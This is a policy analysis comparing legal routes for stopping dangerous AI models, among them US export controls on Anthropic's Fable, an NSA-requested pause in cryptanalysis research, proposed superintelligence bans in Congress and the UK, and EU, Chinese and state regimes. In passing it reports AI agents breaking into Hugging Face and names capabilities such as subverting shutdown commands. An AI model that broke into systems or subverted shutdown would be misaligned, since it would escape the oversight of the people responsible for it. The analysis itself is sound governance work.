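The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the department's regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company, without public rulemaking, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's analysis of the Anthropic order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*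 (2026) describes applying one to an AI model, and to mere access to the model, as unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies a mismatch between the order and the regulation Lutnick cited. The regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Lutnick also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That power fits the order better, but it still applies only if something has been exported. Whether an export has occurred depends on whether the government means to control the model's weights, its outputs or remote access to it.

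Weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. Sending them abroad is plainly an export, and letting a foreign employee handle them is probably a deemed export. But a customer who types a question into Fable never receives the weights. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would not affect customers but would shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic, possibly including some the company needed to fix the flaw. The Biden administration had put weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

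Whether a model's outputs count as exports is a harder question. The regulations define technology to include "information necessary" for developing or using a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable wrote part of such a tool for a user abroad, that answer might count as an export. This theory would let the government restrict particular kinds of answers, but it gives much less support to a ban on the whole model, most of whose answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify a ban, the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which is disputed. Lutnick's letter also named the two models without mentioning any outputs.

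The government's position is weakest on remote access, which is what the order stopped. The department's export bureau explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights or source code.

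The government's best reply is distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a developer can reproduce much of a model's ability from enough answers, access starts to look like a slow release of the technology. The Harvard essay counters by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive, though a court might reject it if distillation turned out to be much cheaper and more effective than reverse engineering.

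Congress has acted as if the law has a gap here. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology by foreigners. The bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) told the department that its order appeared to be a significant new application of export controls.

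Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that using a model through the cloud is not a release. The department lifted the controls a week later, and US courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer affects anyone. The government can therefore use the same theory again without having defended it.

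### Other statutes within the executive's reach

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while President Biden's 2023 AI order was in force, surveys the laws a president could use without new legislation. It concludes that these laws do not provide a full licensing system, though several could serve some of the same functions.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry in the national interest, comes first in the institute's ranking. Biden's order used it to make developers report their large training projects, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. The Act also allows a president to allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the government could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet its conditions, which would come close to licensing training itself. The institute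 considers this unlikely, since no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

The Act's provision for voluntary agreements may be more useful. It lets the president approve agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The institute suggests that such an agreement could cover shared safety standards, or even a pause in the growth of training runs. The antitrust defence would remove one of the main obstacles to leading laboratories slowing down together, but they would have to do so on terms the president accepted. Congress's 2019 renewal of the Act ran to September 2025, so the Act's value now depends on what Congress has done since.

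Export law also covers more than shipments. An American person or company needs a licence to "support" certain foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services, and support includes almost any service that the provider knows may help them. This could apply to an AI company that knowingly served such a customer, but not to one that only had ordinary users abroad.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, may suit online services better than export law. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Harvard essay points out that Congress has barred using the Act against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. The institute also sees promise in conditions on federal funding and in the Federal Trade Commission's power to protect consumers. It sees less in several remoter options, such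 as the Atomic Energy Act and the review of foreign investment.

Most of these powers are suited to collecting information, directing where hardware goes or cutting off particular foreigners. Congress wrote none of them to let a president decide which problems Americans may give a machine.

### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA has asked AI companies to pause work on breaking codes. No other part of the US government has come as close to restricting what AI systems think about.

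VandeHei traces the affair to the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google began telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, and Google's almost stopped in November, according to sources cited by Geo News. The public heard of the danger only on 2 December, when the NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

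The NSA is also considering ways to limit how far customers can use commercial AI to search for weaknesses in codes. Such a rule would extend the restriction from a few laboratories to anyone who uses a chatbot, including security engineers who test a bank's encryption.

The case for a pause is strong here. If a working attack on common encryption leaked, nobody could recall it, and everything still using the old encryption would be exposed. A pause would also give organisations time to switch. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027, and that the weaknesses do not affect the main US post-quantum standards.

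The companies also defended the research, in what reads as a polite objection to the NSA's request. They said that people come to trust codes that survive repeated attempts to break them, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

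Delay also has drawbacks. One of Geo News's sources says the pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, and notes that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A security-clearance rule would add to the difficulty, since American companies employ many foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions or reserve the work for Americans. A pause that lasted until the most important systems had changed codes would be much easier to defend than an open-ended one.

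An outright ban would face constitutional objections to stopping research and publication in advance. A request avoids those objections as long as the companies comply.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The executive also buys AI, which gives it interests of its own. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

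Courts have since ruled differently on two parallel designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

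The majority's reasoning could apply widely, because any developer that hosts or updates its own models can influence them. The concern behind it is reasonable, since an army can't have a supplier switching off its tools during an operation. But the dispute also complicates the claim that the executive is the natural guardian against dangerous AI, because the company wanted limits on what its models would do and the government wanted none. A military that wants the most capable systems has a reason to be lenient with itself, as an AI company does when it judges its own models.

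### Emergency power and favouritism

The designation also affected how people saw the June export order. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's sympathisers could see the order as another step in a campaign to punish the company.

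Commerce published no threshold that Fable had crossed and its rivals had not, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was motivated by security, as it may have been, or by a grudge. Other agencies did not provide a check either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reports. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", a protection the order lacked.

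Defenders of executive power can reply that threats can emerge faster than Congress can legislate. A serious jailbreak can spread in an afternoon, and Congress has had years to write a framework for frontier models but has not produced one. Publishing exact thresholds could also show attackers which abilities the government fears most. These are good reasons to let officials act before they explain their decisions.

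Speed and secrecy are weaker reasons for never explaining a decision. The Fable order lasted 18 days, long enough for the department to give Anthropic written reasons and for a judge to review secret evidence in private. The talks about cryptography ran for months, long enough to consult the congressional intelligence committees, which routinely handle secrets. A law could keep the power to suspend a model overnight but make the suspension expire unless officials justify it. It could also require them to apply the same test to every company. The executive could adopt these limits itself, but it could also drop them when they became inconvenient, just as AI companies can with their safety frameworks.

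## The case for prohibition by elected legislatures

Some people want elected legislatures to ban the most dangerous AI outright, mainly because building a superintelligence may be impossible to undo. Voters can remove a government that sets the wrong tax rate, but they might have no remedy against one that let a company build a system nobody could control. Supporters of a ban therefore argue that only the people, through their representatives, may decide to take such a step, not company executives or officials. They also want the limit written into law because a company can rewrite its own safety framework and a president can revoke an order, but neither can repeal a statute.

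Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the case for prohibition on 3 September 2026, when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders said that the American people and people throughout the world must determine humanity's future, not a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs". Casar complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

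The sponsors also pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models advanced faster than their safeguards, and said none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. That was unfair to OpenAI, which on 18 August had disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and restart, and the sponsors object to leaving that decision to the company.

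A legislature also has an advantage over the executive because its members debate a ban in public and vote on the record, and the resulting law applies to every company. The Commerce Department, by contrast, suspended Anthropic's models by letter, and the NSA made its request about cryptography in private.

### How the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would work

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban would prohibit any person or organisation from developing or deploying a superintelligence, which the Act defines by what a system can do. The ban would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits.

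The pause would affect systems well short of superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion weights in use on about 17 trillion word fragments takes that many operations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice as many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

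The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also need to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is a licensing system in which advanced AI is forbidden unless the department allows it.

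Nobody can say how long the pause would last. Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and the staff would have to write rules, which often takes federal agencies more than a year. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. So Congress would decide about superintelligence itself but leave most decisions about lesser systems to the executive.

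The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. An inspector could watch a company erase a system's weights and backups, but could not rule out that a stolen or downloaded copy survived elsewhere.

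Individuals who broke or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. This penalty may deter a large AI company more than a fine would, because a company that expects to earn trillions from superintelligence could treat almost any fine as a business expense.

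### Supporters and prospects

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Some people who build AI support his bill to ban it. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or disastrously and that people should not take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

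Even some groups that worry about superintelligence have withheld support. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The bill had little chance of passing when Sanders and Casar introduced it on 23 September. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. President Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

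Progressive Democrats pushing a ban on superintelligence may be aiming at later elections as much as at this Congress. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives see the ban as a priority for Democrats who may run for president. The issue also does not divide people strictly by party. In September, Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

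### Casar's "skinny bill"

In November Casar began to promote a narrower proposal. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that he then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this subject alone would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican votes.

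Representative Ro Khanna proposed this before Casar did. In late September he announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

If AI systems slip out of human control quickly, it will probably be because they improve their successors faster than people can check the results. A narrow bill is attractive because it could ban that process and leave chatbots and medical software alone. But when asked on the podcast how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger Act, which, according to Reason, mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The companies would also fight a ban hard. Days after Casar's post, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, so a ban might stop work the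 company was already doing.

### The UK bill

The British Parliament received a similar proposal two weeks before Congress did. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer.

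ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is harsher than the American bill in some respects. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines if it continued. After a conviction, the court would have to order the weights, training data, code and hardware involved to be destroyed, except for anything needed as evidence. Automating AI research would be a crime with the same penalties, so the draft already contains a version of Casar's skinny bill. A developer could not defend itself by showing that it meant well or had followed a voluntary code.

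The draft would also let the home secretary order a company to stop an activity for up to six months if a system's dangerous skills approached a level that threatened national security, even if the company had broken no rule. The order would have to state its grounds and evidence, and the home secretary could renew it only after giving Parliament reasons. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic much less than that in June. The draft binds the Crown, so the army and the intelligence services could not build a superintelligence either.

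The draft bill would punish only activities carried out at least substantially in the United Kingdom, so Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could move the forbidden work to California. Sobel's main aim is therefore an international agreement, which the bill would oblige the government to seek. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he accepts that the bill may not deliver one by itself but says it would compel the government to reckon with the threat.

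More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and seldom have government support. But the government had no settled alternative. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go.

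### Who would decide that a ban can end

Both bills followed a campaign that had started a year earlier. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories included Bannon, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A member of the House of Lords repeated both conditions in a January 2026 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

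The Statement names nobody to certify that either condition has been met. A legislature could ask a national academy or an international panel to judge the scientific one. Whoever chose the panel's members would have great influence over the answer, since many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build them. Including these employees would make the consensus less credible, but without them the panel would lack their knowledge. The legislature would also have to decide how much dissent a "broad" consensus allows. Even a tenth of experts expecting a catastrophe might be too many, since most people would not board an aeroplane that a tenth of experts expected to crash.

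Public buy-in is easier to confirm within one country. A vote to repeal the ban, perhaps after an election fought over it, would be reasonable evidence. A referendum would be more direct, but the United States has no national ones. Neither would show that people in other countries had agreed, although an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger them just as much. Because Sanders appeals to "people throughout the world," this is a problem for any ban that one national legislature can lift.

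### What polls have found

Opinion polls could help to measure buy-in, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the weeks before it published the Statement, and found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence on conditions, so it supports the Statement better than the Act. The institute also campaigns for a ban, and its survey used the phrase "until it is proven safe", which is easy to agree with.

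Gallup, which had no such campaign, asked more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025 to choose between safety rules and speed. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. That shows broad support for regulation, but people who want safety rules could still oppose a ban or a pause. Both polls came before the break-ins of summer 2026, and the questions in both left out what people would give up. Support might fall if they mentioned delayed medicines or a Chinese lead.

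### Permanence, China and lost benefits

The Statement would let a ban end on stated conditions, but the Act sets none. This is a fair criticism of the Act, because its permanent ban would still apply if researchers learned how to keep such a system under control. Legally, however, "permanent" means only that the ban has no expiry date, and a later Congress could repeal it. Repeal would normally need a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. A determined minority could therefore keep the ban in place long after scientists and most voters had changed their minds. The sponsors could meet much of the criticism by requiring Congress to vote again every few years on the basis of an expert report, but then a future Congress under pressure from the industry could end the ban by not renewing it.

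The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objects to the United States acting alone. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the danger (ITIF, 2026). The sponsors answer that the Act would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders also urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on limits. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement, but said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

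How much the Chinese lead would matter depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Sobel argues that nobody could, and that it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If he is right, a country gains by staying out of the race even if its rivals stay in. This argument supports the permanent ban much better than the pause, because systems far below superintelligence can still help an army or find flaws in an enemy's software. The pause would stop American work on many of these systems while Chinese work continued. Sanders and Casar could reduce that disadvantage by raising the 10^25 threshold or limiting how long the pause can last.

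ITIF also complains that the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The bill would spare smaller specialised models, but some breakthroughs may need the large general ones that it would pause. People who want to prevent an irreversible event have to act on a prediction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July made loss of control less speculative, though they were a long way from threatening humanity.

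Reason doubts that the bill would spare existing products. It notes that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one precursor trait, and that the sponsors themselves have said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their account, the bill would outlaw models that companies already run. Reason also objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do, before they have harmed anyone, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

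The complaint about banning potential harm is weaker than the others. Governments already forbid private citizens to possess nerve gas, whatever they intend to do with it. But an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, whereas a chemist can tell whether a flask contains nerve gas. Under the Act, that developer could face prison for a capability nobody intended or predicted, if a jury decided that going ahead had been reckless. ControlAI's draft partly addresses this by requiring a scheme to protect developers who took prescribed precautions and reported an accident themselves. A similar scheme in the American bill would give researchers who discover a forbidden capability a reason to report it instead of hiding it.

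## The case for a specialist regulator with standing rules

Even a legislature that bans superintelligence needs someone to judge individual systems, and Sanders and Casar would create a new department to do this. Others would skip the ban and rely mainly on such a body, letting most AI development continue while technical staff checked the most capable models against published standards, as regulators already do with medicines and aircraft.

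In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The company runs trials and submits the data, and the agency's doctors, chemists and statisticians usually aim to decide within about a year. If they refuse, they send the company a letter listing the problems. The company can fix them, ask for a hearing and eventually go to court. Every applicant faces the same legal test.

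Anthropic had neither a specialist regulator nor standing rules to rely on when the Commerce Department suspended its models in June 2026. A standing regulator sets its threshold before anyone crosses it, which makes favouritism easier to spot. It can also update a technical standard without waiting for a new statute. But the argument depends on having a standard worth applying, and testers know much less about measuring a model's dangers than doctors know about measuring a drug's.

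### Amodei's proposal

Two days before that suspension, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a regulator of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that AI regulation should be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei had thought such rules premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He changed his mind after Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how good AI had become at hacking.

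Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed version, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would publish test results, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models.

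An agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

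Anthropic suggests several ways legislators could guard against abuse. They could make the agency sue for these remedies except in emergencies, when a restriction would take effect at once but lapse unless a court upheld it. They could also forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and give companies quick access to the courts.

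With these protections in force, officials could still have suspended Fable overnight. But they would have needed one of the four grounds, and would soon have had to explain to a judge why rival models with the same capabilities stayed on sale. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do what Fable did, the order would probably have failed.

Forbidding the agency to act on its own view is the most doubtful of these protections, because the outcome would depend heavily on an evaluator the company chooses. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate them and assign the best ones at random. But an official who thought an evaluator had reached the wrong conclusion could only question its qualifications or its access.

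The comparison with aviation also makes the proposal sound stricter than it is. No airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified it. Under Anthropic's framework, companies need only engage an evaluator "regularly", and the fourth ground covers models "as deployed", so a company could often release a model before anyone outside had judged it. Releases would still be "allowed unless forbidden", though under a much better procedure than the one the Commerce Department followed.

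OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The plan would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models but give it no power to "approve or block deployments", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as a sharp difference between the two companies. Under OpenAI's plan, a bad result could embarrass a company or frighten its customers, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

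### What the EU's AI Office can do

The European Union already has a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, with the power to take a model off the market. The AI Act places duties on all providers of general-purpose models. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models' weights. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

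*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers of the EU AI Office. It can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code.

The third power is over the model's availability. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion. The Commission can also make a company's own promises binding and close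 the case, as it does in competition law.

Companies have the protections that supporters of standing rules want. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that gives companies the same procedural rights as the EU's law on unsafe products. Under that law, officials must state the exact grounds for a decision, explain how to appeal and, except in urgent cases, hear the company before deciding.

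But under the Act, a provider must only notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. It does not need a licence or other approval to finish training the model or release it. The AI Office also prefers to start with dialogue. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogue "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

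The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. Amendments made in July 2026 moved the start of the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will follow in August 2028. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the amendments also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, and that ban has been in force since 2 December 2026. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

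The office began using its new powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to get their house in order and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By mid-October the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, stresses that these were requests and not findings against either company.

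### China's filing system

China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

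The company first tests the model against detailed government requirements. A technical document from February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample, and refusals of at least 95% of the questions that a model should refuse. The company then sends the results and information about its training data to the regulator's provincial office. Officials can test the model themselves before the national regulator decides. A company that needs this "filing" can't lawfully launch without it, so the system works much like a licence.

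The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, and Chinese companies have built strong models under these rules, so requiring approval before release need not stop an industry. But the tests are a poor guide to regulating dangerous capabilities, because they focus on what a chatbot tells the public, starting with politics. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing.

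### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states have mostly required companies to publish safety rules and follow them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a safety framework and a report on every new frontier model it releases. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

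SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, which the European law never mentions by name. Developers normally send the state a summary of those assessments every three months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the developers the act covers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that companies with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of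 critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and also takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

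These laws improve on voluntary frameworks by making it harder for a company to abandon its promises quietly. But the fines are small, since $1 million is 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The published record may matter more, because investors, journalists and people suing for damages can use it.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI statute to enforce, but it can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in almost any industry. In October 2026 it confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety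 probe* (2026).

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company that advertised that it closely monitored its agents, but ignored the alarms, might meet that test. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The unfairness test could apply to a company that made no promises, but the FTC would have to show the injury and weigh it against all the model's benefits.

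The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general law, but its settlements can impose strict terms. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures, and in 2023 a settlement barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The FTC could therefore seek the deletion of a frontier model, but only after building a case that the company had broken the law. Deception cases also give companies a reason to promise less. The state laws reduce this problem by requiring large developers to put their safety commitments in writing.

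| Law or authority | Can it stop training? | Can it stop internal use? | Can it stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No clear power | Disputed | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall, but no prior approval needed |
| China's generative AI rules | No | No, if the public has no access | Yes, for public services that must file |
| California SB 53 | No | No, but companies must assess the risk | No |
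| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Only through an order or settlement in a case | Only through an order or settlement in a case | Only through an order or settlement in a case |

### States or Congress

One of the fiercest disputes in American AI policy is whether the states should have this role at all. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. This is called pre-emption. Supporters of pre-emption say that a model released in California is available everywhere, so one state can in effect regulate the whole country, and that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no frontier safety law, so pre-emption could leave no safety rules in place.

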